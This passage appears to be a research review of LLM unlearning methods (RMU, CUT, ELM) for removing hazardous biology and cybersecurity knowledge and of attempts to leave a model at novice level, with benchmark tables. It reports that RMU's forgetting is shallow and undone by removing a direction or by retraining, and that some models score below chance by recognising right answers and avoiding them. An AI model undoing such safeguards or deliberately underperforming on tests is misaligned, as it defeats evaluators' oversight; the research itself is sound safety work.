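Their example is a model that should forget that a man's father was a florist and his mother a game developer. If RMU succeeds completely, the later layers receive the same activations for both parents, so the model must give the same answer about both. The same would apply to a basic and an advanced question about ransomware if both triggered the forgetting. A novice can answer the basic question but not the advanced one, so a model in this state couldn't behave like a novice, whatever the value of c.

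### Why a random push works

Dang, Pham and colleagues argue in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* that RMU suppresses knowledge by making the model less confident in its next word. A model scores every possible next word before choosing one, and after RMU the highest score tends to be lower. When no word scores far above the others, the model produces wrong or nonsensical text.

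They also tested which layers RMU works in, keeping c at 6.5 and applying RMU to one layer of Zephyr-7B at a time. It worked in layers 3 to 10 and largely failed from layer 11 onwards. In the early layers, the activations on forget texts were shorter than 6.5, and training lengthened them towards the target. In the later layers, they were already longer than 6.5 and hardly changed.

This fits Li and colleagues' view that length matters. So does Dang and colleagues' variant, Adaptive RMU, which sets the target's length to a fixed multiple of the original activation's length. It was more effective than ordinary RMU in most layers. At layer 7 it lowered the WMDP biology score to 23.7%, compared with 28.8% for ordinary RMU, but it also lost nearly two points on MMLU. If the goal is to match a novice, the lower biology score is a worse result, because it moves the model from slightly above chance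 to slightly below.

A short 2024 research note, *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, reports that on hazardous prompts, Zephyr-7B's activations suddenly become much longer at the layer where RMU acts, as if a large amount of "junk" had been added. On other prompts, the model works more or less as before. The note suggests that neurons that used to respond to hazardous text now write the random direction, although preliminary checks were inconclusive. Removing the junk direction restores fluent answers and part of the lost knowledge. In a comment on the note, one of the WMDP researchers wondered whether RMU should still count as unlearning.

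In *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026) argue that the angle of the activations matters more than their length. They tested RMU on four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using a score that combines forgetting with retained general knowledge. RMU raised the score from 0.28 to 0.40 on Mistral-7B, but barely changed it on Llama3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Olmo3-7B.

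Their own version trains the activations to point in a random direction, regardless of their length. It did better than RMU on three of the models, with 0.43 on Mistral-7B, but scored 0.00 on Llama3.1-8B. It also adjusts α during training, so the gains may not come from the angle alone. The direction is still random, so this disagreement doesn't support using a novice direction.

### Does the direction matter at all?

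Replacing CUT with RMU changed both the direction and the starting point of the target. A cleaner comparison keeps CUT's formula and replaces only the direction, h. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) defines a method that does this by adding c times a random direction to the old activations. *Beyond Forgetting*, by Dang and colleagues, compares random directions with meaningful ones.

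One way to find a meaningful direction is to train a classifier to separate two sets of prompts, such as true and false answers, and use its weights as the direction. This draws on many examples, so it is probably more reliable than CUT's single pair of prompts. But the meaning of the direction made almost no difference to forgetting. On Zephyr-7B, the average of the WMDP scores for biology and computer security fell from 54.4% to 25.6% with a random direction and to 28.2% with the "truth" direction. On Mistral-7B, the average was 25.5% with the random direction and 25.0% with the "truth" direction.

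The choice of direction made a large difference to the other results. With the truth direction, Zephyr-7B's score on a multiple-choice test of truthfulness rose from 39.0% to 44.9%, while a random direction left it about the same. With a direction for refusal, Llama-3-8B refused 100% of a set of harmless instructions, up from 3.8%. A direction taken from prompts that ask for capital cities raised Zephyr-7B's accuracy at naming capitals, when given only the country, from 24.6% to 69.0%.

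Dang and colleagues don't report testing a novice direction, but their results suggest that it would probably remove about as much hazardous knowledge as a random direction, and also make the model behave more like whatever "novice" means in its activations. This behaviour might spread beyond the hazardous subject, as refusal spread to harmless requests, so the model might also give novice-level help with something like a tax form.

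Qwen2.5-7B is an exception to the pattern. A random direction lowered its WMDP average only from 64.4% to 58.8%, while a direction taken from prompts with worked maths examples lowered it to 41.6%. The maths direction also lowered MMLU from 71.8% to 58.7%, so the extra forgetting was partly general damage. Still, the result suggests that the choice of direction can matter for forgetting.

### Is a smaller push the answer?

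A model that reads "You are a novice at chess" still has its knowledge of chess in its weights. If we reduced c until the activations matched those produced by such a prompt, and trained the model towards them, it would mostly learn to act like a novice.

Other results suggest that a small push isn't enough. Dang, Pham and colleagues found that RMU removed less as c got smaller. In *Beyond Forgetting*, adding a meaningful direction while the model was running, with no training, changed its behaviour, but its WMDP and MMLU scores either stayed the same or fell together. A small push may therefore change the style but leave the knowledge, while a large one makes the knowledge hard to use and the text hard to read. A setting in between could be useful, but none appears in the published scores for CUT.

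Another option is to represent ignorance with questions about invented people and things, which no model can know anything about, instead of the word "novice". Dang and colleagues describe work by Shen and others that moves a model's activations on forget texts towards its activations on such questions. This is meant to produce a model that can't answer but still writes coherently. The questions capture missing knowledge more directly than CUT's prompts, but they represent complete ignorance, so this method would be better suited to removing all knowledge of a subject than to keeping a beginner's understanding.

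Most of the newer methods no longer try to move activations towards a novice's. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticises RMU's random direction for being unselective, and makes the largest changes to the activations that matter most for the forget texts. *Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections* (2025) argues that a random direction is inefficient because part of it points towards the topic to forget, and removes that part.

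Shkabrii and colleagues drop the target direction and train the activations to carry no information about the next word of a forget text. The model can then give varied and fluent answers, so it might replace the florist and the game developer with an actor and a literature professor. The researchers say an unlearned model should score 25% on WMDP.

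## Can a model's answers be matched to a novice's?

CUT and RMU change a model's activations, which the later layers then turn into words. ELM works on the words directly, by training a copy of the model to match the original model's prediction of what a novice would write next. The copy can imitate a novice only as well as the original model can, and training also has to stop when the copy reaches the right level.

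### How ELM sets its target

A language model can also serve as a classifier. If a passage is a thousand times more probable after an opening line about an expert than after one about a novice, an expert probably wrote it. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a novice rather than an expert wrote the passage equal its probability after the novice line divided by its probability after the expert line, times a constant that reflects how common novices and experts are.

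Gandikota and colleagues apply this comparison to every possible next word w in the forget texts:

target(w) ∝ plain(w) × (novice(w) ÷ expert(w))^η

"Plain" is the original model's probability for the word with no opening line, while "novice" and "expert" are its probabilities after the novice and expert opening lines. The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so the last step is to divide the results by their sum, which cancels the constant of proportionality. The exponent η (eta) sets how much weight the comparison between novice and expert gets.

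Suppose a forget text on heart disease reads "The chest pain came from", and the possible next words are "ischaemia" (a poor blood supply), "stress" and "gas". With η at 1 and the invented probabilities below, the value for "ischaemia" is 0.6 × 0.2 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 0.17, for "stress" 0.3 × 0.5 ÷ 0.2 = 0.75, and for "gas" 0.1 × 0.3 ÷ 0.1 = 0.3. Dividing each value by the sum, about 1.22, gives the target.

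| | ischaemia | stress | gas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| After the novice line | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| After the expert line | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Target with η = 1 | 0.14 | 0.61 | 0.25 |
| Target with η = 2 | 0.02 | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| Target with η = 10 | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Target with η = 500 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

### When is the target really a novice?

The target equals the novice's probabilities when η is 1 and the plain model already writes like the expert, because the "plain" and "expert" terms cancel and leave only "novice". In the example, the plain model and the expert differ a little, so the target for "ischaemia" is 0.14 instead of 0.20. The two may be close for real forget texts, because a model continuing a virology paper probably already writes like a virologist.

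When plain and expert match, the formula simplifies to:

target(w) ∝ expert(w)^(1 − η) × novice(w)^η

Setting η to 0 changes nothing, and values between 0 and 1 blend the expert with the novice. When η is above 1, the exponent on "expert" is negative, so the target penalises words that experts use, even those that novices also use.

Gandikota and colleagues set η to 500. At that strength, nearly all the probability goes to whichever word has the highest ratio of novice probability to expert probability. In the example that word is "gas", although the novice would say "stress" more often. Even a ratio 1% higher than another word's becomes an advantage of about 145 to 1. A real model has tens of thousands of words to choose from, so the highest ratio could easily belong to one that no novice would write.

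They chose 500 after a search in which lower values removed less knowledge and did less damage to general ability. As with CUT, the formula only sets a target, and the model may finish training far short of it. But a setting that high makes it hard to describe the target as a novice's answer.

### The rest of the training

ELM's loss has three parts, each with its own weight:

Total loss = λ₁ · erase loss + λ₂ · retain loss + λ₃ · fluency loss

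The erase loss measures how far the copy's probabilities are from the target on the forget texts. The retain loss measures how far they are from the original model's plain probabilities on the retain texts.

The fluency loss trains the copy to write whole answers. The original model, steered by the same formula, first writes a continuation of a forget text. The copy then trains on that continuation but not on the forget text before it, so it doesn't relearn the expert material. Before the continuation, Gandikota and colleagues insert a line describing the subject as harmful, with a suggestion to "change the topic to something more fun and interesting". The copy therefore learns to change the subject, which most beginners don't do when they don't know an answer.

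ELM also freezes the original weights and adds a small adjustable correction, called a low-rank adapter, to the weight matrices in layers 4 to 7. The correction is the product of a tall, narrow matrix and a short, wide one. With the rank of 4 that Gandikota and colleagues chose, correcting a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix takes 32,768 adjustable numbers instead of nearly 17 million.

Training only the adapters protects the model's other knowledge. Training all the weights in the chosen layers of Zephyr-7B lowered its WMDP biology score to 25.4%, but it also lowered its MMLU score to 45.2% and its MT-Bench conversation grade from 7.3 to 3.4. With the adapters, the MMLU score was 56.6% and the conversation grade was 7.1.

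### Results on small and large models

ELM brought every model's WMDP score fairly close to chance. The last column shows how improbable the text is under a second model, and lower values usually mean more natural text.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP computer security | MMLU | Improbability of text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 64.4 → 29.7 | 44.3 → 27.2 | 58.5 → 56.6 | 6.0 → 10.9 |
| Llama3-8B | 71.2 → 33.3 | 45.3 → 26.6 | 62.1 → 57.2 | 9.1 → 4.5 |
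| Qwen2.5-32B | 82.7 → 33.1 | 61.8 → 27.1 | 80.8 → 78.4 | 3.2 → 4.8 |
| Llama3-70B | 82.4 → 33.7 | 54.8 → 28.2 | 77.7 → 75.2 | 2.8 → 4.8 |

The two large models started with much more hazardous knowledge and lost only about 2.5 points on MMLU. Their biology scores of about 33% suggest that they could still answer roughly 11% of the questions without guessing. They also depended less on the fluency loss to stay fluent. Llama3-70B's text scored 4.3 without that loss, slightly better than with it.

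Gandikota and colleagues also used linear probes on Zephyr-7B and found almost no trace of the correct answers at any layer after either ELM or RMU. Both methods produced unusual activations on forget texts in the early layers. The activations returned to normal by the middle layers after ELM but stayed abnormal through the final layer after RMU, which may be why RMU's text was less natural.

To see what each part of the loss contributes, they removed or replaced one part at a time on Zephyr-7B.

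| Version of ELM | WMDP biology | WMDP computer security | MMLU | Improbability of text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 29.7 | 27.2 | 56.6 | 10.9 |
| No erase loss | 64.8 | 42.7 | 58.0 | 2.7 |
| No retain loss | 24.3 | 25.8 | 23.6 | 22.0 |
| No fluency loss | 27.6 | 26.4 | 55.7 | 29.8 |
| Noise as the erase target | 57.9 | 28.7 | 57.8 | 10.9 |

The version without the erase loss was trained to write the same evasive, novice-style continuations as the complete version, but it kept almost all its hazardous knowledge. Learning to write like a novice therefore did little to remove that knowledge.

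Replacing the erase target with noise worked for computer security but removed little biology knowledge. So the target's content seems to matter more for ELM than the direction of the push does for methods like RMU. But because the comparison replaces the whole target, it doesn't show whether the novice line contributes anything or whether steering away from the expert would be enough.

Ashuach, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *CRISP*, tested ELM independently and got worse results in biology. On Llama-3.1-8B, ELM lowered the WMDP biology score only from 68.3% to 41.4%, while the score on high school and college biology fell from 76.8% to 62.2%. RMU lowered the WMDP score further, to 34.5%, and kept the high school and college score higher, at 67.8%. In computer security, ELM lowered the hazardous score from 41.0% to 30.8% and the school and college computer science score by only one point.

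Ashuach and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 4 grade the fluency of the models' writing from 0 to 2. On biology, the original model scored 1.24, RMU 0.56 and ELM 0.25. RMU therefore scored higher than ELM, the reverse of Gandikota and colleagues' ranking on Zephyr-7B. Neither ranking is conclusive, because Ashuach and colleagues were promoting a rival method and the two papers used different models and measures. They also complain that ELM can abruptly change the subject even when the question is harmless. This is a plausible side effect of the line about changing the topic, and a serious fault in a model meant to help biology students.

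### A novice for a target and a blank for a goal

One of Gandikota and colleagues' three goals for erasure is "innocence", which means that the model shouldn't show "any traces of knowledge" of the erased subject. They treat scores near 25% as success, so a model that matched a typical beginner, including on the few answers a beginner knows, would not meet this goal.

They may never have wanted the model to answer like a typical beginner, since one of their example opening lines, "The following text reflects no knowledge of bioweapons", describes no knowledge at all. But the forget texts also cover ordinary virology, where a model that knows nothing is much less useful than one with a beginner's understanding.

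The formula doesn't require a novice who knows nothing. Gandikota and colleagues mention "expert in biology" as an alternative to the novice, and a prompt describing a first-year biology student would fit just as well. With η near 1, the target would be a student's answer, including the parts the student gets right. This seems a better way to aim for novice level than the published settings, if the model can predict what a first-year student knows.

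The sample answers give some reason to doubt that a model's answers can be matched to a novice's. Asked about a protein from the Epstein–Barr virus, an altered model wrote, "does the novice writer really not know the connection to EBV". It seems to have picked up the word "novice" from the training prompts. A rambling reply to a question about a security tool came from a self-described "total rubbish coder" who mentioned drawing cat cartoons. Real beginners rarely draw this much attention to their inexperience. The model learned to play a character, though the multiple-choice scores show that ELM also removed or blocked knowledge.

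### How well can a model imitate a novice?

Education researchers have studied this question closely because they want simulated pupils for trainee teachers to practise on. They usually find that a model told to act as a novice shows more knowledge than a real novice would.

In *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (2026), models took a reading test as Norwegian fifth-graders, with a reminder that a pupil may not always answer correctly. Real pupils averaged 68.7%, while the models scored close to perfect, and the more capable models imitated the pupils less well. Random guessing produced a spread of scores closer to the pupils' than any of the leading models did.

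*Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) uses the term "competence paradox" for this problem. A model can't set aside a method once it has learned it, so expert reasoning shapes even its attempts to sound inexperienced. The problem also shows up over time. A beginner with a misconception tends to repeat the same mistake, but according to *From Mastery Profile to Simulated Response* (2026), simulated students given a plain prompt repeated theirs as little as 7.8% of the time on open-ended Python problems. BEAGLE, a system that enforces the student's limits with software around the model, raised this to 86.2%.

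If the novice line barely changes the model's factual predictions, ELM's target has the same flaw. For a factual word, the ratio between the novice and expert probabilities would be close to 1, so an η of 1 would barely change that word's probability. The ratio would be far from 1 mainly for words that reflect style. This may be part of why ELM needs such a large η, although Gandikota and colleagues don't offer this explanation.

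More detailed prompts do better, at least in benchmark scores. Apartsin, Sason and Aperstein (2026), in *Toward a Benchmark for Controllable Simulation of Imperfect Students*, gave Claude, DeepSeek and GPT-4o lists of the maths skills that a pupil had and lacked. They measured the typical gap between the requested profile and the model's accuracy, where 0 is a perfect match. The gap was 0.46 to 0.59 with instructions or examples alone, but using both reduced it to 0.08 for fourth-grade maths and 0.12 for fifth-grade.

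However, the models were instructed to make consistent mistakes on the missing skills, and the scoring treats 0% accuracy on those skills as ideal. On fourth-grade questions, Claude's accuracy on them was 7.6% of its normal level. A pupil who lacked a skill would guess and get about 25% of these four-option questions right, so a model can score that badly only by recognising many of the right answers and avoiding them. By the same measure, a pupil who had mastered half the skills and guessed on the rest would have a gap of about 0.18, which is worse than the gap for the model that was pretending to lack skills.

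### Can forgetting stop halfway?

Since the prompted novice is unreliable, another option is to ignore it and make the model forget less. Gandikota and colleagues varied the weight on ELM's erase loss for Llama3-8B. The WMDP biology score was 70% at a weight of 0, 43% at 0.5, 37% at 1, 34% at 1.5 and 35% at 2, while MMLU stayed at 62% or 63%. The weight does control how much the model forgets, but most of the drop occurs between 0 and 0.5. Scores between 43% and 70% presumably need a weight in that interval, which they didn't test.

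The weight on the retain loss has a similar but smaller effect. Raising it from 0.5 to 1 left more hazardous knowledge in place (the biology score rose from 31% to 37%), and raising it further made no clear difference. At 0, the model lost all its knowledge, including general knowledge.

Stopping the training early is even harder. When Gandikota and colleagues tested the model at intervals, its hazardous knowledge dropped suddenly about halfway through, and the rest faded slowly. To get a score in the middle, a developer would have to stop during the sudden drop, and the resulting model might have an odd mixture of knowledge.

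Liu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *PS²*, built a setting that can be adjusted much more finely. They run a strong model and a weak one side by side and mix their scores for each next word (the logits, which a final step converts into probabilities):

mixed score = (1 − p) × weak score + p × strong score

When p is 1, only the strong model generates the text, and when p is 0, only the weak one does. This is the same blend as ELM's target for η between 0 and 1 when the plain model matches the expert, with p in place of 1 − η. But the novice here is a real weak model instead of a strong one following a prompt. Liu and colleagues made it by training a model with 1 billion parameters on typical student errors generated by GPT-4o. These included misunderstandings of a principle and slips in carrying out a method.

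To match a particular score, they tried several values of p on a set of questions and kept the one whose score was closest. When they simulated three, five or seven levels of student this way, the higher levels consistently scored higher. When they used prompts instead, the students meant to be weaker sometimes outscored the stronger ones.

They also checked whether the simulated students found the same questions hard as real ones did, using 422 maths questions and the answers of 5,533 students. The correlation between simulated and real difficulty, where 1 would be perfect agreement, was 0.44 with a strong model of 3 billion parameters and 0.38 with the best prompting method. So simulated students can match real students' average score and still differ a good deal from them in which questions they can answer.

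The mixing happens while the two models generate text, so the strong model keeps all its knowledge, and anyone who has it can run it alone. But the mixture could serve as a training target, as ELM's formula does. The developer could choose p so that the mixture scores like a beginner, then train a single model to match the mixture. This would avoid both the prompted novice and the exponent of 500. The training might remove the knowledge from the weights or only make it harder to reach.

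### Simulated beginners in Python

In *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models*, Song, Guo and Lin (2026) used unlearning to produce simulated students at several levels. They wanted a simulated beginner for people to teach, because explaining a subject to somebody else is a good way to learn it. They worked with Mistral-7B and 2,074 multiple-choice questions on Python programming, covering 22 concepts such as functions and lists. The questions came from public websites and ChatGPT-5.1.

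The researchers chose the 16 concepts with the most questions, 1,823 in total, as the knowledge to forget. They put the first 10% of those questions in the retain set, along with all 251 questions on the other six concepts. The next 50% formed the forget set, which they used in steps of 10 percentage points. They measured forgetting on the last 40%, which the model never trained on.

For each question in the forget set, training moved the model away from the correct answer and towards three plausible wrong ones. In one respect, the result is closer to a real beginner than the blank that ELM leaves, since beginners often have misconceptions. For example, Python programmers link a new error to an earlier one to keep both visible, which helps with finding the fault. Asked why a programmer would do this, an altered model explained fluently that it hides the earlier error for security.

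The original model answered about 85% of the test questions correctly. After forgetting 10% of the questions, it answered about 75% correctly, and after forgetting 40% or more, it answered less than half correctly. Accuracy fell steadily with each step, and the results were averages over five runs, so chance is unlikely to explain the decline.

This is the best evidence so far that unlearning can stop at an intermediate level, though it isn't clear what made it stop. Song and colleagues always trained for 20 passes through the forget set, so a larger set also meant more training, from roughly 450 updates at the lowest level to about 2,250 at the highest. The longer training may have mattered as much as the additional questions. Song and colleagues also don't give separate scores for the six concepts the model was supposed to keep. Some of the fall could come from a general tendency to pick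 wrong answers, which would affect those concepts too.

According to the paper's abstract, the altered models gave more novice-like responses than models that were only prompted to act as novices. The studies of simulated pupils make this claim plausible, but the paper's results include no figures for prompting, and its discussion leaves the comparison to future work.

Song and colleagues then retrained the altered models on the forgotten questions and their correct answers. Accuracy improved at every level but did not return to 85%, and the shortfall was larger for models that had forgotten 30% or more. It also helped to have another model, DeepSeek-V3.2, explain each mistake and to train the student model on the explanation before it tried again. The model that had misunderstood linked errors chose the right answer after this training and explained it correctly. This is a success for a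 teaching tool, but a safety team would want relearning to be as slow and expensive as possible.

The method lowers the model's overall accuracy without matching which questions a beginner would get right. Song and colleagues split the questions by their order in the dataset, not by difficulty, so easy and hard questions could both end up in the forget set. A model that gets 60% of both the easy and the hard questions right has the same average as a beginner who gets 90% of the easy half and 30% of the hard half, but the beginner is far more reliable on the basics.

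The choice of concepts may even have made the model's knowledge less like a beginner's. The model was supposed to forget the 16 most common concepts, which Song and colleagues call canonical, and keep six rarer ones, but beginners usually learn the common topics first. A version aimed at novice level would instead divide each concept's questions by difficulty.

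## Why do the basics disappear along with the advanced material?

After Li and colleagues applied CUT to Zephyr-7B, the model could still answer most college biology questions but did no better than guessing on introductory virology. Losses like this have two main explanations. The training texts may not show which basics the model should keep, or basic and advanced knowledge may be too entangled to separate, whatever texts the developer chooses. Both explanations seem partly right, and they suggest different remedies.

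### What CUT took and what it left

Li and colleagues reported separate scores for the four MMLU subjects closest to the knowledge they were removing. All figures are percentages of correct answers.

| MMLU subject | Zephyr-7B, original | Zephyr-7B, CUT | Yi-34B, original | Yi-34B, CUT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| College biology | 65.3 | 64.6 | 88.2 | 81.9 |
| Virology | 52.4 | 22.9 | 56.6 | 27.7 |
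| College computer science | 50.0 | 47.0 | 67.0 | 52.0 |
| Computer security | 63.0 | 50.0 | 84.0 | 46.0 |
| All 57 subjects | 58.5 | 57.0 | 72.9 | 69.0 |

CUT removed knowledge by topic rather than by depth. Virology and computer security, the subjects nearest to the two forget sets, lost the most in both models, even though their questions are introductory. If CUT removed knowledge by depth, college biology should have lost more than introductory virology.

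Some of the smaller differences may be chance. The college computer science test has only 100 questions, so Zephyr-7B's loss there amounts to three answers. Yi-34B's losses are much too large to be chance. Corrected for guessing, its computer security score fell from about 79% before CUT to 28% afterwards. Yi-34B started with higher scores, and Li and colleagues used different settings for it, so the comparison with Zephyr-7B doesn't prove that larger models lose more.

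The older methods don't solve this problem. After SCRUB, Zephyr-7B scored 41.0% on virology and 62.0% on computer security, but it also retained much more of the hazardous knowledge.

### Removing economics but keeping econometrics

CUT also damaged neighbouring subjects when Li and colleagues used it on harmless fields such as law. *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) ran the same tests on Zephyr-7B with RMU and found similar damage.

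| Removed subject | Score on it, before → after | Neighbour to keep | Score on it, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | 58.1 → 27.3 | Econometrics | 47.4 → 41.2 |
| Law | 45.0 → 27.8 | Jurisprudence | 74.1 → 37.0 |
| Physics | 41.8 → 27.0 | Mathematics | 34.6 → 29.2 |

The model answered only seven fewer of the 114 econometrics questions correctly, but it lost half its correct answers in jurisprudence. So the problem isn't limited to viruses and malware. Replacing CUT's novice direction with a random one didn't fix it.

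These tests are a poor guide to novice-level knowledge, however. In the economics test, the model is supposed to forget high school economics but keep econometrics (the use of statistics to study economic data), which is usually a university subject. A model that passed perfectly could explain how to run a regression on prices but not what makes prices rise. The tests are useful for measuring whether a neighbouring subject survives, but a beginner's knowledge lies inside the subject that the developer is removing.

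Liu and colleagues also tested their own method, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. A separate classifier checks whether each question seems to belong to the forbidden subject. If it does, the method adds noise to the numbers that represent the question's words, so the model receives a garbled version. Scores on the forbidden subjects fell to between 20.6% and 24.5%, while scores on all three neighbouring subjects did not change. Telling an economics question from an econometrics question is therefore fairly easy, and the difficulty comes from changing weights that help to answer both. But the classifier blocks easy economics questions along with hard ones, and all the knowledge is still in the model.

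*Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) dampens the neurons that contribute most to a model's unsupported statements. On these tests, the resulting model scores 14.2% on economics, which the paper presents as the strongest forgetting, and 52.7% on the subjects to keep. But a score so far below chance suggests that the model can still identify many of the right answers and selects other options, like the models that imitated weak pupils.

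### A retain set with no basics in it

CUT's training does little to preserve introductory virology. When a research paper contains both a basic fact and laboratory methods, the forget loss changes the activations for both equally strongly. Only a retain text about the same fact would counteract this, and the general Wikipedia text in the retain set rarely covers such facts. The retain loss can therefore stay near zero while the model loses them. Li and colleagues acknowledge that CUT "cannot determine exactly what knowledge to unlearn and retain" from this set.

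Given how CUT's loss works, it makes sense that retain texts more similar to the removed material taught that material back to the model. If an introductory text and an advanced one produce similar activations, the forget loss rewards changing those activations while the retain loss penalizes it. The weights can't fully satisfy both, so either some of the hazardous knowledge survives or some of the basics are lost.

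The paper's direct evidence for relearning is unclear. Li and colleagues applied CUT to Mistral-7B and then trained it on computer security texts, which restored its score on the hazardous questions. They write in the main text that these texts came from the computing retain set, which CUT hadn't used, but in the graph's caption they write that the texts came from the forget set. If they used the retain set, harmless computing texts were enough to undo the unlearning, which is much more surprising than recovery after training on the forget set.

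Li and colleagues published the biology and computing retain sets they had not used, and encouraged other researchers to find methods that could make better use of them. But general text has remained a common choice. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) used unrelated Wikipedia text when removing hazardous biology from Zephyr-7B. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) did use the published computing texts, and lowered Zephyr-7B's score on the WMDP computer security questions from 43.1% to 26.5% while its MMLU score fell by less than a point. However, those texts cover general computing rather than the basics of security.

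### Drawing the boundary more finely

Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* that the retain set in effect defines what the model forgets. The facts to forget form a short list and the model should keep everything else, but training can only roughly indicate the boundary between the two.

Peleg and colleagues' main example is the *Challenger* disaster of 1986, in which a space shuttle broke apart shortly after launch. They wanted the model to forget 25 facts about the disaster and keep everything else, including facts about the shuttle's earlier flights. They first trained Llama-3.2-3B with a coarse retain set, which covered related topics but not the shuttle itself. The model's accuracy on questions about the shuttle fell from 44% to between 0% and 16%, depending on which of six unlearning methods they used. Accuracy generally fell less on more distant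 topics, such as other space missions.

The damage sometimes depended on a single word. One test question was which letter is the first to appear a second time in "Challenger". The original model correctly answered L, but five of the six altered models gave wrong answers or nonsense. RMU's disruption occurred whenever "Challenger" was capitalized and never when it wasn't. The same could plausibly happen with "virus" or "exploit", which appear in children's books and homework as well as in hazardous texts.

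Peleg and colleagues then trained the models with a finer training set. It included facts about the shuttle, questions with the same wording about unrelated things, and questions that used the same words in another sense. It also asked for each forbidden fact in more ways. With the simplest of the six methods, the model's accuracy on retain questions rose from 23.8% to 45.2%, compared with 51.1% for the original model. Retention improved with five of the methods. With the sixth, NPO, it fell by one point, but the model forgot far more of what it was supposed to forget.

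This seems to conflict with Li and colleagues' experience that similar retain texts interfere with forgetting. The choice of method may explain part of the difference. RMU, which has the same retain loss as CUT, was the only method that didn't forget much better with the finer set. With either set, at least one phrasing of the question brought out every one of the 25 facts. Similar retain texts may therefore be more of a problem for methods that push activations than for methods that train the model's answers.

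Whether the basics survive also depends on the subject. Knowing when *Challenger* first flew doesn't help anybody work out how many seconds its last flight lasted, so the model can keep one fact without the other. But basic biology helps a model work out more advanced biology. Even with separable facts, those closest to the removed topic were the hardest to protect. Peleg and colleagues used their method, JensUn++, to remove four topics in turn from each of three models. The models' scores still fell by between 2.7 and 9.4 points on questions about the people and things most closely connected with those topics. JensUn++ also trains the model to reply that it can't verify the information, so the result is less like a novice than like a model that refuses to answer.

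### Does shared structure cause the damage?

A better retain set should help only up to a point if the model uses the same internal structure for basic and expert knowledge. Researchers have long suspected that this entanglement makes unlearning more harmful, but this is hard to test because comparing two subjects or two methods changes several things at once.

Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, changed the model instead. They trained six small models, with 254 million parameters each, on the same English Wikipedia articles. They varied how much of the training used selective gradient masking, which confines what the model learns from biology articles to a small part of its weights. The six models used it for 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of their training steps. By three measures, models trained with more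 masking had activations for biology that were further apart from those for other subjects.

They then tried to remove biology from all six models with RMU and two other unlearning methods:

- Weighted gradient ascent trains the model to predict biology articles badly and other articles well.
- Weight divergence regularisation trains the model on the other articles while pushing its weights as far as possible from their original values.

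To compare the models fairly, Wybitul and colleagues tested each one after it had forgotten the same amount of biology. At that point its loss on biology articles had risen by 0.4, so it gave each correct next word about two-thirds of its former probability on average. They then measured how much worse each model had become at predicting the articles it was supposed to keep. With weighted gradient ascent and RMU, this decline was about 4 times smaller in the most separated models than in the most entangled one. With weight divergence regularisation it was only about 1.3 times smaller, and the results for the different models overlapped.

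This is good evidence that entanglement causes some of the damage, because the texts and the unlearning methods were the same throughout, but Wybitul and colleagues point out that their training may also have changed other properties of the models. The pattern also doesn't always hold. With RMU, the model given the special training for only 20% of its steps did about as well as the most separated ones. RMU did very little damage to other subjects in any of the models, so its fourfold difference is between two small numbers.

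The experiment separates biology from other subjects, not basic biology from advanced biology. The forget set included an article explaining what a cell is along with articles on genetics. The closest thing to a test of nearby knowledge came from articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment, which the unlearning methods never saw. Unlearning damaged knowledge of these subjects more than knowledge of distant ones. With two of the methods, separation reduced this damage, but the results for RMU were unclear. Introductory and advanced biology share even more words and ideas than biology and medicine do, so they are probably more entangled and harder to separate during training.

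### Harmful and harmless uses of the same idea

ConceptGuard, the test by Kale and Harris, has 2,583 pairs of responses covering 68 concepts, such as encryption, surveillance and chemical synthesis. Each pair contains a harmful response that uses the concept and a harmless one of similar length and structure. The harmless responses serve as the retain set, so every text to forget has a close match among the texts to keep.

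A second model grades the answers for harmfulness on harmful questions and for helpfulness on harmless ones. The main result is the difference between the two averages:

separation = helpfulness − harmfulness

A model that answers everything or nothing gets a score near 0, and a perfect model gets 1. Kale and Harris first trained each model on both halves, then tried to remove the harmful half with four methods. Besides gradient ascent and RMU, they used SimNPO, which penalises a model for assigning high probability to harmful responses, and UNDIAL, which trains it on its own predictions after lowering the probability of the harmful words. For comparison, they trained another copy of the original model on the harmless half alone.

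| Version of the model | Llama-3.1-8B, harmfulness | Llama-3.1-8B, helpfulness | Llama-3.1-8B, separation | Qwen-2.5-3B, separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| Trained on both halves | 0.65 | 0.59 | −0.06 | −0.13 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| SimNPO | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| RMU | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| UNDIAL | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
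| Trained on harmless half only | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.56 |

RMU did best on both models, but it achieved only about half as much separation as the model that never saw the harmful half. On Qwen-2.5-3B, it barely improved on the original model. Gradient ascent made Llama-3.1-8B as harmless as it had been originally, but removed most of its helpfulness. All four methods trained the model to preserve the harmless half, so even a closely matched retain set doesn't guarantee a clean separation.

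The model affected which concepts survived best more than the method did. Automation was among the three best-separated concepts for three of the four methods on Qwen-2.5-3B, but among the three worst for all four on Llama-3.1-8B. This is consistent with the damage depending on how each model organises its knowledge. If so, a developer couldn't assume that basics that survived in one model would survive in another.

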